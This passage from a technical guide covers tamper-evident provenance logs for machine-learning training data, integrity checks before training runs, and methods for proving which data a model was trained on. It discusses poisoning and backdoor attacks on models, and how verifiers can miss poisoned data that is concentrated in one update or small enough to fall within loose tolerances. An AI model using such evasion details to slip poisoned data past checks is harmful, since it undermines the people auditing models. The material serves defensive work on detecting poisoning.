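- A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, but 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1.
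- Some programs choose whichever distortion the half-trained model finds hardest, so an auditor would have to repeat the training up to that point.

A team can measure how far its replays drift by saving one variant in every thousand, which takes 180 megabytes in this example. This tests the replay method but doesn't show that the training program used the variants it saved, since a compromised program could save harmless variants and train on others.

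### What an entry should contain

For lasting changes, the entry has to identify the old record and the new one and explain the step between them.

| Field | Content | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Hash of each entry that the new record came from | Nobody can find the copies of a poisoned record |
| Result | Hash of the new file, and the label | Someone can swap the file after the edit |
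| Operation and parameters | For example, a crop and its four coordinates | An auditor cannot repeat the edit |
| Software | Name, version and hash of the script | A different version may give different pixels |
| Effect | Adds a record, or replaces its parent | The job may train on both the wrong label and the corrected one |
| Signer | The person or service in the certificate | A dishonest editor can deny the change |
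| Time | A date from a witness or timestamping service | The editor can backdate the change |
| Reason | A short explanation | A reviewer has nothing to compare the change with |

The parent field should contain the hash of the parent's entry, not only of its picture, because two identical pictures can have different histories. Each entry's hash covers its own parent field, so a single hash identifies the whole line of descent back to the original.

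The agencies don't mention anything like the effect field, but the training job needs it because a flipped copy is normally added to the training data alongside the original, while a corrected label replaces the wrong one.

When a script applies the same settings to a million images, the team can describe the operation once. *AI Model Passport* (2025) does this for prostate scans. Its log names each preparation step, such as converting the scans to another file format, and lists the software, version and parameters, including the image size. One entry can tie such a description to individual images by including the root of a separate Merkle tree, where each leaf holds the hash of a parent image and the hash of the resulting image.

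In Dahme's pipeline, each stage signs its output before the next stage uses it, and each clip's hash links its spectrogram to its audio file. Neither the signatures nor the hashes record the settings used to convert the audio into a spectrogram, so an auditor who finds an odd spectrogram can't check it against those settings.

### Three entries for image 0417

The example log had eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and entry 5 was image 0417 with the label "truck". Suppose a script now crops the photograph, and an annotator looking at the crop sees that the vehicle is really a car. The log gains entries 8 and 9 (all the hashes are made up):

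| | Entry 5 | Entry 8 | Entry 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Add original | Crop | Correct label |
| Parent | None | Entry 5, hash 7e02 | Entry 8, hash c4d9 |
| Image hash | 62ab | e810 | e810 |
| Label | truck | truck | car |
| Parameters | None | Left 800, top 600, width 1,600, height 1,200 | "truck" to "car" |
| Software | Import script 1.2 | Crop script 2.0 | Labelling tool 4.1 |
| Effect | Adds | Adds | Replaces entry 8 |
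| Signer | Data manager | Crop service | Annotator |
| Time | 3 March 2026 | 10 March 2026 | 12 March 2026 |
| Reason | First collection | Vehicle too small in frame | Passenger car, no cargo bed |

Entries 8 and 9 have the same image hash, so an auditor can see that the annotator changed only the label.

Entry 9 corrects the crop's label, but the original in entry 5 is still wrongly labelled "truck", and the training job will load both. When an annotator corrects a label, the labelling tool should follow the parent links and offer the same correction for the original and every other copy.

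The same parent links help if a record turns out to be poisoned, because a program can use them to list all its variants in seconds. The agencies suggest augmentation as one way to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them, but a script that augments the whole dataset also copies the poisoned examples. If a team had saved ten variants of each of Dahme's 48 mislabelled clips, it would have 480 more false labels to find.

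### Replaying an edit

To check entry 8, an auditor goes through five steps:

1. Fetch the original photograph and confirm that its hash is 62ab and that entry 5 is in the log.
2. Verify the crop service's signature on entry 8 and its right to make such edits.
3. Install the recorded version of the crop script and its libraries.
4. Crop the photograph with the recorded coordinates.
5. Hash the output and compare it with e810.

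The last step can fail even when the crop is perfect, because two versions of an image library may compress the same pixels into different bytes, which gives the files different hashes. The entry should also contain a hash of the decoded pixels, along with the width, height and colour format. A crop saved in a lossless format such as PNG will match on the pixel hash.

A resized photograph saved as a JPEG may not match on either. The team then has to keep the result itself and state a tolerance, for example that no pixel may differ from the replay by more than two levels out of 255:

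max |x′ − x″| ≤ τ

where x′ is the stored result, x″ is the auditor's version and τ is the tolerance. The training job still checks the stored file's exact hash, so the tolerance does not help an intruder who alters the file later. It does give some room to a dishonest editor, who could hide a faint pattern in the result before signing the entry. A tight tolerance limits this.

Where possible, it is better to use preparation steps that always give the same output for the same input. *A Deterministic Forensic Preprocessing Framework for Heterogeneous Network Datasets* (2026) builds a pipeline for network records from steps of this kind, such as renaming fields and converting dates to one format. If every step is deterministic, the whole pipeline is too, and the framework checks this by running the pipeline repeatedly and comparing hashes. A team that copies the test should run it on two different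 machines, because repeated runs on one machine can't reveal differences caused by other libraries or processors.

An auditor can't replay the label correction in entry 9, since it was a person's judgement. The only way to check it is to look at the picture.

### Text with many parents

Text rarely goes through crops and flips, but developers change it in ways that are harder to record.

**Deduplication** removes repeated documents. Whether a document is a duplicate depends on what else is in the dataset, so this operation's parent is the whole previous version. The entry must include the signed root of that version, the rule for near-matches, the similarity threshold and any seed. It must also state which copy the program kept, because two near-identical articles may differ only in the sentence an attacker changed.

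**Filtering** also removes documents without creating new ones. One entry can cover the whole operation if it contains the hash of a list with one bit per document, 1 for keep and 0 for drop. For 260 million documents, the list takes up 32.5 megabytes. If a model did the filtering, the entry also needs that model's hash, because anyone who can swap the filter can change which documents the next model trains on.

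**Redaction** replaces names, addresses and similar details, which the agencies recommend. The entry must not contain the removed text or an ordinary hash of the old text, since anyone could recover a missing phone number by trying every possible number until the hash matched.

**Tokenisation** turns text into the numbers that a language model reads. The same tokeniser file and software version normally give the same output every time, so the team can record how the output was made instead of storing it. The next step is harder to record because the program joins documents and cuts them into pieces of equal length. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, a piece of 4,096 tokens contains all or part of about five of them. The entry needs the hash and token range of each of these documents so that the team can trace the piece to its sources.

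**Synthetic rewriting** uses a language model to write new training text from existing documents. The entry should list every source document, the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. The team must also store the output, because the same model and seed may not give the same text on different hardware, and a commercial provider may withdraw the model. The rewriting model's training data also influences the text, and the team usually knows very little about that data.

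In all these cases the history is no longer a simple chain. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes the usual structure as a Merkle directed acyclic graph. Each item contains the hashes of all its sources, which can include datasets, scripts and settings. No item can be its own ancestor, because its hash would have to exist before the item did. If a summary draws on 1,000 documents, their hashes take up 32 kilobytes, so the entry can instead hold the 32-byte root of a tree over them, and the team can keep the full list elsewhere.

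### The cost of keeping every version

An append-only database keeps every old version, and the storage it needs depends mostly on whether it stores unchanged files again. Suppose a team has a dataset of a million photographs of 500 kilobytes each and releases a new version every month, replacing 2% of the photographs and correcting 5% of the labels each time.

Twelve complete copies take up 12 × 500 = 6,000 gigabytes. The alternative is to store each file once under its own hash and let every version refer to it:

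500 + 11 × (0.02 × 500) = 610 gigabytes

The entries add about 1.8 gigabytes at one kilobyte each, so sharing the files saves about 90% of the storage. Correcting a label adds only one kilobyte because the photograph is already stored. At two US cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, the bill is about $12 instead of $120, so cost is a poor reason to delete the history of a dataset this size.

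Saving augmented images takes more storage, because a cropped JPEG shares hardly any bytes with the original file. Five 200-kilobyte crops of each photograph would take up another 1,000 gigabytes, while their entries alone would take up 5 gigabytes. A team can delete crops it knows it can reproduce exactly, but then it has to keep the old software working for as long as it might need those crops.

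### Atlas

People forget to write entries, and they make mistakes in them. *Atlas*, a paper from Intel Labs (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), proposes having software write them automatically. The paper considers companies that hire an outside firm to prepare data or train models but cannot fully trust the firm's operators.

Atlas runs a small program called an attestation client next to each pipeline:

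1. The client hashes every dataset, model and settings file that enters the pipeline and asks a verification service to check them against the log.
2. The pipeline runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program's memory and can sign a statement of which software is running.
3. The client records the operations and any changes to the data or the model.
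4. It hashes the output and writes a record that includes the hashes of the inputs' own records.
5. It signs the record with a key that the protected environment generated, and sends it to a transparency log.

Each pipeline can have its own Merkle tree. To connect them, Atlas puts the root of one pipeline's tree into the root of the next. In simplified form:

R_training = H(R_preparation ‖ T_training)

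where T_training is the top of the tree for the training records alone. If someone rewrites an entry from the preparation stage, R_preparation changes and no longer fits the training root. An auditor who is interested only in training can check that tree without working through all the earlier records. Spoczynski and colleagues point out that whoever runs the log has to choose between a few large trees and many small ones, since this affects both speed and who can see which records.

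Their prototype connects to Kubeflow, an open-source system for running machine-learning pipelines, and stores its records in an extended version of Sigstore's Rekor log. The records use the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where media came from. The tools for that format had poor support for models, so the researchers wrote about 2,300 lines of code to improve it.

They tested it by fine-tuning two models, a BERT language model and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Training took less than 8% longer. For BERT, most of the extra time went into writing the records. Reusing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half.

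Spoczynski and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the paper gives no running times, dataset sizes or number of runs to put the 8% in context. Both tests started with fine-tuning, so they don't show how much overhead Atlas would add to an image pipeline that saves a million crops. The researchers argue from the design that Atlas would detect tampering, but they report no experiment in which they altered a dataset and Atlas detected the change. The protected environment covered only the main processor, while most training happens on graphics processors.

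Atlas makes it hard for the operator to run one script while claiming to have run another. It can't verify that the approved script was a good one. Its records describe whole datasets and models, so a team that wants to track image 0417 still needs entries for individual records.

### Edits and sources in C2PA

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed records that each describe the history of one item. These records are commonly called "content credentials", and NSA and its partners recommend them for tracking the origin of media and other data. C2PA's technical term for such a record is "manifest", which is different from a dataset's manifest, a list of hashes.

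A credential has a list of actions and a list of ingredients, the standard's word for source material. In C2PA's example, a newspaper editor crops a press photograph and darkens its edges. The new credential starts with an "opened" action that points to the original as its parent, and then lists the two edits. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) shows how an action can also record the date and the software's name and version. This covers several of the fields that entry 8 needs.

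The standard's own vocabulary isn't detailed enough to replay edits. *Writing assertions and actions*, the Content Authenticity Initiative's documentation for open-source tools for the format, gives an example of resizing that contains only the word "resized" and no dimensions. A team can add its own named parameters, such as the coordinates of a crop. If it used a tool whose effects it doesn't know, it can mark the list of actions as incomplete, which is more honest than omitting them without saying so.

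The Content Authenticity Initiative's *manifest reference* allows an item only one parent, so a text that a model wrote from twelve documents can't list all twelve as parents. The "inputTo" relationship is the better choice because it covers anything used in a computation. The 2026 guidance uses it to record fully how an image was generated, with the prompt, reference pictures, seed and number of processing steps each listed as an input. The guidance also warns that prompts may contain personal information.

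For datasets, C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes several arrangements:

- A dataset in a single file gets one credential, which contains the file's hash.
- A dataset of many files gets one credential at the top, with every file as an ingredient. Photographs may also have credentials of their own.
- A file that has no room for a credential, such as a text file, gets a separate credential file next to it.
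- A large collection gets a list of addresses and hashes, with separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation parts.

The last arrangement protects how the data is divided, which a list of records may miss. The guidance notes that an attacker can poison a model by changing this division, or even the order in which the model processes the data. But the published example contains just one video in each part, and shows little about how the method would work for a million files.

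The C2PA standard lets the software that writes a credential leave some of a file's metadata out of the hash, and gives image rotation as an example. That may be reasonable for a news photograph, but in a training set, someone could change the rotation setting so that the training program loads a truck upside down, and the credential would still be valid. The team's own entry should therefore include a hash of the entire file.

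A credential also does not make a history append-only. Anyone with a trusted signing key can write a new credential that leaves out earlier edits, and anyone can remove a credential from a file. The simplest way to combine the two systems is to keep the credential with the photograph and put the credential's hash in the log entry.

### Deleting from an append-only log

Besides the irrelevant older material that the agencies mention, a team may have to delete a record because someone makes a legal request or because the team discovers illegal images. But removing an entry entirely would change the root and look like tampering.

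The easiest solution works because nobody needs an entry's content to recompute the root. For image 0417, the team erases the photograph and the content of entry 5, keeps the 32-byte leaf hash L5, and adds a signed deletion notice with the date and reason. The training job uses the stored L5 to recompute the root and skips the record. It must also confirm that every missing record has a valid notice. Otherwise, an intruder could remove all the correctly labelled trucks and claim that the team had deleted them.

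An outsider may be able to guess a record from the leaf hash that remains, just as a witness could. Suppose the entry included the vehicle's number plate, and an outsider knows or can guess everything else in it. Current British plates have two letters, two digits and three letters, so there are at most 1.2 billion of them, and a good graphics card could test them all in about a second. The remedy is again a random value r, which the team adds before hashing and keeps secret:

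L = H(0x00 ‖ r ‖ d)

To delete the record, the team erases r along with the content d. Without r, nobody can test guesses against L. The team has to protect the image hashes in other entries in the same way, or someone with a copy of the photograph can search for those hashes.

A second method is to encrypt every record with its own key and destroy the key when the record must be deleted. This works even when the team can't erase the data itself, as on write-once storage or old backup tapes. NSA and its partners list "cryptographic erase" among the secure ways to clear a drive before reuse, but destroying one key for a whole drive can't delete just a single photograph. A million 32-byte keys take up only 32 megabytes. But if a backup of a key survives, the record can still be decrypted, and nobody can prove that no copy of the key exists. Separate keys also prevent the team from storing identical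 files only once, because their encrypted copies differ.

The most drastic method is to start a new log. The team copies the entries it wants to keep, links the new log to the old root as it would when changing vendors, and destroys the old log. No personal data or hashes remain, apart from the old root, but no consistency proof can connect the two logs, so an insider could change other records during the move. An outside auditor should compare the logs before the team destroys the old one, and sign a statement that only the listed entries are missing.

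| Method | What remains | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion notice | Leaf hash | May reveal simple data unless the team used a secret random value | Routine deletions |
| Destroyed key | Encrypted data and its hash | A forgotten copy of the key restores everything | Write-once storage and backups |
| New log | Old root | No proof that the other entries are unchanged | Rare, large deletions |

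For most teams, the deletion notice with a secret random value is the right default, since it keeps the rest of the log verifiable. With any method, the team also has to follow the parent links and delete the crops and other copies. Deleting the record and its copies does not change a model that has already trained on the record.

### The right to erasure

European law limits the choice. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain cases, for example when it no longer needs the data or when they withdraw their consent. A traffic photograph with a recognisable face or number plate is personal data. The exceptions include scientific research that erasure would seriously impair, but a company training a commercial model can't count on them. The company normally has one month to respond to an erasure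 request.

The most relevant official guidance is a set of draft guidelines on blockchains, which the European Data Protection Board published for consultation in April 2025. The Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advises organisations to avoid putting personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles. It says that encrypted data and hashes of personal data may still be personal data. It also rejects technical impossibility as an excuse for not complying, and warns that an organisation that made no provision for deletion might have to delete the whole chain.

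Unlike the users of a public blockchain, a data team with its own log controls the copies and can erase an entry's content when it has to. The main risk is that people type personal details into the log itself. For example, a deletion notice that names the person who requested it would create a new permanent record of that person. The team should record the reason as a code and keep the correspondence elsewhere.

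The legal status of the leftover hash is less certain. While the team still has the photograph or the random value, it can link the hash to a person, so it should treat the hash as personal data. Once it has destroyed both, there is a good argument that the 32-byte hash no longer identifies anyone. The French regulator, CNIL, similarly said in 2018 that destroying such a secret comes close to erasure, though it did not treat the two as always equivalent. The same reasoning applies to destroyed encryption keys, but less strongly, because the encrypted data still exists and someone might one day break the encryption.

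The GDPR also requires an organisation to tell those who received the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A log of deliveries makes this much easier. *Attestream* (2026) describes one for data that a provider sends in instalments. Each delivery record contains the customer's signature, the hash of that customer's copy and a link to the previous delivery. The hash differs between customers because the provider hides a fingerprint in each copy, so a team locating one photograph also needs to know which original each copy came from.

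### The re-release of LAION-5B

LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion captioned image links, shows how hard it can be to delete entries openly. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries it suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material, 1,008 of which outside organisations had confirmed. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it. In August 2024 it published a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links.

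LAION had compared its list with lists of known illegal material from child-protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. It removed 2,236 links, about 0.00004% of the dataset, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. LAION noted that many of the links were probably dead already, so fewer than 2,236 likely still led to illegal images.

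In effect, LAION started a new log without a signed link to the old one. An ordinary deletion notice giving the positions of the 2,236 entries would have been dangerous, because anyone with an old copy of the list could have used the notice as a directory of abuse material. Leaving plain hashes of the links would have had the same effect.

Yet people who had downloaded the old list needed to know what to remove. LAION let them compare the old and new lists and delete whatever was missing from the new one. It said that this would not expose the illegal links, because most of the missing links were harmless. The lists' totals differ by roughly 300 million links, which fits this account.

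The drawback is that an outsider who compares the lists can't tell which of the missing links were illegal, or whether LAION removed any for some other reason. A signed log would not fully solve this, because proving that LAION removed only certain entries would reveal which ones they were. One of the child-protection organisations could have checked both lists privately and signed the result.

Organisations that had downloaded the pictures had a bigger task, because they had to find the files and any crops or resized copies made from them. An organisation whose entries recorded each picture's address and the image it was made from could have found them all with one search. An organisation that had kept only a folder of renamed images would have had to compare every picture with the child-protection organisations' hash lists, and an exact hash of an illegal image would not match a crop of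 it.

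## The integrity check before a training run

Signed entries protect a dataset only if a program checks them before training starts. NSA and its partners ask organisations to clean their data before every process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, and it makes sense to repeat the integrity check just as often. The full check has seven steps:

1. Write the dataset's root and its number of entries into the run's settings, so that every machine uses the same version.
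2. Verify the signature on that root and the certificate behind it.
3. Get a consistency proof from the root that the previous run used, and verify it.
4. Read every stored file, recompute its hash, and rebuild the root from the results.
5. Go through the entries added since the previous run, and confirm that each one documents its change and has an authorised person's signature.
6. Write the root into the run's own record before training begins.
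7. During training, hash each file again as the program loads it.

If a job is set to use only the "latest" version, a correction may arrive while 64 machines are starting up, and some of them will then train on the old version and some on the new one. Verifying the signature and the consistency proof takes well under a second, so the job should do it before reading terabytes of files. It should take the previous root from its own records, because an intruder in the database could supply a false one. A first run has no previous root, so it can use the root that the witnesses signed when the team set up the log.

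A program can do most of the review of new entries. It checks that each entry has the required fields, that its parent is in the log, and that the signer is allowed to make that kind of change. It can't tell whether the stated reason for a change is true, so the person who starts the run should see a short summary of the changes, with the number of records in each class. If an insider relabelled 48 trucks in Dahme's dataset with valid signatures, the summary would show the truck count falling from about 260 to 212.

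If the team records the root before training, it can't later pick a cleaner version of the dataset and claim to have used that. When the run ends, the team adds the finished model's hash. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes also recording the start and end times and a checksum of the training logs, and tying the signed record to the model's hash. A buyer can then confirm that the record belongs to the exact file they downloaded.

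### A pass without reading the data

The easiest way to get a false pass is to verify the manifest's signature without rehashing the data. Few teams would do this on purpose, but several shortcuts that look reasonable have the same effect.

A database may store each record's hash in a column next to the record. A program that rebuilds the root from that column won't detect changes to the records themselves. For example, if an intruder changes the label on image 0417 but not its stored hash, the rebuilt root will still match the expected one.

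Some programs skip files whose size and modification date haven't changed, as many copying tools do. But an intruder can keep the size the same by replacing a five-letter word with "car" and two spaces, and anyone with write access can reset the date.

A third shortcut is to hash only the new records and rely on the consistency proof for the old ones. The proof compares only hashes in the log and doesn't check the stored files, so it still passes if a photograph from two years ago has changed on the disk but its log entry has not.

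The usual test with an altered copy of the dataset exposes all of these problems if the team changes an old file and then restores its original date. The program should also report how many bytes it read and how long it took, because a check of 50 terabytes that finishes in ten seconds cannot have read all the data.

### Data that changes after the check

A training run may read from the database for weeks. If the job loads image 0417 twelve days after the check ends, an intruder has twelve days to change it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A run that makes 90 passes over the data reads each image 90 times, and an intruder could change the image before any of those reads.

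One remedy is a read-only snapshot, a view of the storage that later edits don't affect. The team has to take the snapshot first, then hash it and train from it. If the team hashes the live database before taking the snapshot, someone can still change a file in between. A snapshot protects against people who can write to the database, but a storage administrator may be able to replace the snapshot or point the training job at a different one.

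Checking files as they are loaded also protects against tampering by the storage administrator. The program reads a file into memory, hashes those bytes, compares the result with the manifest, and decodes the same bytes. If it instead opens the file a second time to decode it, the administrator could change the file between the two reads. Many jobs also copy the data to a local disk during the first pass and read that copy afterwards, so the program has to hash what it reads from the copy as well.

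Any machine can hold the hashes of a million records in memory, but the hashes of a billion may not fit. Large text datasets usually pack thousands of documents into one file, so storing one hash per file keeps the list short.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe a system for proving facts about how someone trained a model. They assume that an attacker controls the host computer and can alter its disks at any time, so their system hashes data when the program uses it. If the dataset fits in protected memory, the system hashes it once while loading it. If not, the system hashes each record on access and combines the results with a multiset hash, which gives the same value in whatever order the records arrive. This matters because training programs usually read records in random order. The simplest version is a sum:

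M = H(x₁) + H(x₂) + … + H(x_n) mod m

where x₁ to x_n are the records and m is a large fixed number. Plain sums of ordinary 256-bit hashes are not safe, because an attacker who can choose many records may find a different set with the same total. Practical designs use much larger numbers or a secret key.

A multiset hash is useful as evidence for an outsider, but it is complete only at the end of a pass, when the model has already trained on any altered record. To keep altered records out of the model, the program has to compare each record with the manifest before training on it.

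If the training program checks each record as it loads, a full check beforehand is not strictly necessary, since no altered record can reach the model. The full check is still worth doing for most datasets because it finds problems before the team spends anything on the run. It is less worthwhile for a language model that reads its data only once, because it doubles the amount of reading.

### Other files the check has to cover

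An attacker can change what a model learns without editing any photograph or document.

| Item | What a change could do |
|---|---|
| Labels | Turn trucks into cars |
| Split file, which assigns records to training or testing | Move every truck into the test set, so that the model never trains on one |
| Mixture weights, which set how often each source appears | Show the model one source ten times as often |
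| Tokeniser | Exchange two words throughout the text |
| Preprocessing code | Add a mark to every truck as the program loads it |
| Starting model, for fine-tuning | Bring in a backdoor that the new dataset doesn't contain |

Mixture weights are easy to overlook because they are just a few numbers in a settings file. The average number of times a model sees each document from a source is:

r = w · T / N

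where w is the source's share of the training mix, T is the number of tokens in the whole run, and N is the number of tokens in the source. In a run of 260 billion tokens, a source with 1 billion tokens and a weight of 0.4% appears about once. If someone moves the decimal point and makes the weight 4%, the source appears about ten times, and every document still has the right hash.

A changed tokeniser causes damage after training. If someone swaps the token numbers for "truck" and "car" during training, and the finished product uses the original tokeniser, the model will confuse the two words everywhere.

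The team could store all these files as entries in the log, so that the dataset's root covers them. But code and settings change much more often than data, so it is usually simpler to put their hashes in the run's record next to the root and have the responsible engineer sign the record.

The checking program needs protection too, because an intruder who can edit one line of it can make every check pass. The team should install the program from a signed release and store it, the authority's public key, and the last accepted root where the database's administrators can't change them.

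### What a full check costs

How long the hashing takes depends on the slower of two things, the processors and the storage:

t = D / min(c · h, b)

where D is the size of the dataset, c is the number of processor cores, h is the hashing speed of one core, and b is the speed at which the storage delivers data. Suppose one core hashes 1 gigabyte a second. Then 64 cores can hash 50 terabytes in about 13 minutes. If the storage delivers only 20 gigabytes a second, the check takes about 42 minutes, and 44 of the 64 cores have nothing to do.

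These speeds are assumptions, and the one relevant published measurement is much slower. Meiklejohn and colleagues reported 800 seconds for a one-terabyte file, which is 1.25 gigabytes a second for their whole machine. At that rate, 50 terabytes would take about 11 hours. A program that hashes one file from beginning to end can use only one core, which would explain the low speed, but a slow disk would explain it equally well. A team should hash many files at once, and should time the check on a terabyte of its own data before relying on any estimate.

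Small files can also slow the check down. Fifty terabytes of 500-kilobyte photographs is 100 million files. If the storage can open 20,000 files a second, opening them all takes 83 minutes, however fast the cores are. Packing the photographs into larger files avoids most of this delay.

Running the check on 64 cores for 42 minutes takes about 45 core-hours, which cost roughly $2 at five cents each. If 1,000 graphics processors at $2 an hour each are idle during the check, the team loses about $1,400. It can avoid this loss by checking a snapshot before it reserves the graphics processors, then hashing the files again when it loads them.

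The whole check takes about five seconds on one core for 10,000 photographs (5 gigabytes), so an organisation with a dataset of that size has no need for a faster method.

### Checking a sample instead

A team with a very large dataset may want to check only some of the records. If k of N records have changed, the number of random checks that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one is roughly:

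n ≈ 3N / k

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation fails when k is very small. For example, if only one record has changed, the team has to check 95% of the dataset to have a 95% chance of finding it.

| Changed records | Dataset | Checks needed | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 9,600 | about 600 | 6% |
| 250 | 1 billion | about 12 million | 1.2% |
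| 1 | 9,600 | 9,120 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 billion | 950 million | 95% |

Sampling saves hardly any time in the second row, even though it reads far fewer documents. A billion documents of 4 kilobytes each take up 4 terabytes, and reading them all takes 200 seconds with the storage in the earlier example. Reading a sample of twelve million documents scattered across the disks would take 120 seconds at 100,000 reads a second. For the 9,600 sound clips, both methods finish in seconds.

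Sampling is also a poor substitute because a successful attack may need very few changes. Even if the sample contains no changed records, the job still trains on all the records that nobody checked. The sample also has to be unpredictable, because if the program always checks the same 600 records, an intruder can avoid detection by changing only the others.

Sampling works well between runs. A program that rehashes a random 1% of the records every night has a 95% chance of finding a single changed record within 300 nights, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If 48 records have changed, it has the same chance of finding at least one in about a week. Sampling also makes sense for archives on tape, or in cloud storage that charges for each file retrieved.

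### Proof that a run used the data

Hashing the data as it loads is enough for a team that trusts its own training program. But a customer or regulator has only the team's word that the program ran and produced the finished model. The team could have checked one dataset and trained on another.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) named this problem "proof-of-training-data" and defined it. A developer trains on dataset D* and obtains a model with weights W*, then gives a verifier a transcript containing the data, the settings and a series of model checkpoints. With high probability, a valid protocol accepts an honest transcript and rejects one that reports a different dataset, whatever feasible method the developer used to forge it.

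The verifier could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them together. Choi and colleagues instead combine several cheaper tests. The verifier repeats a few short segments of the run and compares the results with the model checkpoints. It also measures how well the model has memorised particular examples:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

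where d is an example from the reported data, W is a model checkpoint, and loss measures the model's error. Models briefly overfit to what they have just seen, so M should jump at the first model checkpoint after the model trains on d and then fade. If there is no jump, the developer may have skipped that example.

The developer must also derive both the random seed for the starting weights and the order of the data from the dataset. Otherwise, the developer could choose a seed and an order that made a false dataset seem to lead to W*.

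The tests add as little as 1.3% to the computation required for the run. But the verifier sees all the data and weights, and Choi and colleagues admit that the method will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. This makes it unsuitable for detecting poisoning, which may take only a few hundred documents. It is better at exposing a developer that hides a large part of its data.

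### Replaying part of the run

Newer systems make the developer commit to each stage of training as it happens, then repeat a random sample of the stages. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, designed one for scientists who check each other's models. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes a Merkle root over its model checkpoints. The verifier draws ten segments of 50 training steps, repeats them, and measures how far the result is from the one the trainer reported:

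e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the model at the start of the segment, w′ is the reported model at the end, and ŵ is the verifier's own result. A value near 0 means that the two agree. A value of 1 means that the trainer invented the segment by reporting the same model at both ends.

If the trainer invented a share s of the run and the verifier draws k segments, the chance of catching this is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k. The same formula applies to a second signer who samples corrections. If 10% of the run was invented, the verifier needs 29 segments to have a 95% chance of catching it. With ten segments, Nguyen and colleagues' system accepted between 31% and 47% of runs that were 10% invented, depending on the type of model. It rejected every run in which they had corrupted the training labels, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs.

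The lowest rate of label corruption tested was 10% of the examples, 20 times the rate Dahme needed, so these results don't show that the system would detect 48 corrupted labels, and it may well miss them. Graphics processors don't always give identical results, so the verifier has to tolerate some difference. For one type of model, the tolerance was so loose that a segment with 15 invented steps out of 50 passed. The verifier catches a trainer who tampers with just one segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time.

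The models had at most 500,000 parameters. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier trains a reference model first. Repeating the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues have not yet implemented the published roots.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tested a similar idea on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The "witness" is a record that the trainer produces, not an independent party. For every update to the model, the software writes a signed entry to an append-only chain. The entry contains a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the model before and after the update. The software then repeats a random 1% of the updates exactly. Anyone with the record can ask whether the run used a particular example, and can get evidence that it did not. Training the largest model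 took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

Liu and Sharma report that secretly substituted data is almost certain to be detected at the amounts that poisoning attacks need, but they spread the false data evenly over the run. By the same formula, 250 poisoned documents have a 92% chance of detection (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) if each is in a different update, but only a 1% chance if the trainer puts them all into one. A large run may process millions of tokens in each update, so the documents would easily fit, although a model might not learn the backdoor as well from a single update.

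The larger weakness is that the software runs on the trainer's computer. Liu and Sharma hide the software's signing key inside a deliberately unreadable program and assume the trainer can't copy or alter that program. Such programs have a poor security record. Within about two years, cryptographers broke the 2003 design that the paper cites.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof avoids that assumption. It is a piece of data that lets anyone check that a computation gave a stated result, without revealing the private inputs. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the computation or trust the computer that did it.

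*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves a model was made by running a declared training program on a public starting model and a committed dataset. The commitment is close to what a team with a signed log already has, because it uses Merkle trees to cover the sources, the preprocessing and the licences. It also covers quotas for how much of each source the run may use, so it would expose a changed mixture weight. A separate part of the proof shows that the program chose its batches by the declared rule.

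The system covers only fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on modules and leaves the main model unchanged. Each training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, so proving a run of 1,000 steps would take roughly five to nine hours. Verifying the final proof took less than 200 milliseconds. The proof requires simplified arithmetic, which made the model slightly worse, raising its perplexity by 2–3%.

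*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the size of that model as not reported, so its speed is hard to judge. The paper gives clearer figures for a similar system, VeriLoRA, which took 122 to 249 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a day of fine-tuning would take nearly three years on the same hardware.

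The proofs are slow because they must account for every intermediate value in exact whole-number arithmetic, which graphics processors aren't built for. Xia and colleagues also cite a test in which committing to about 1.1 gigabytes of data and proving a statement about it took 463 seconds on a server processor. An ordinary hash of the same data would take about one second at the speed assumed above.

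Some "proofs of training" don't verify the training data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on given test sequences. That may be useful to a buyer, but a model trained on the wrong dataset could also reach that score.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to avoid proving every step. The developer first publishes a single value:

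c = H(H(architecture) ‖ root of the dataset ‖ root of the starting weights)

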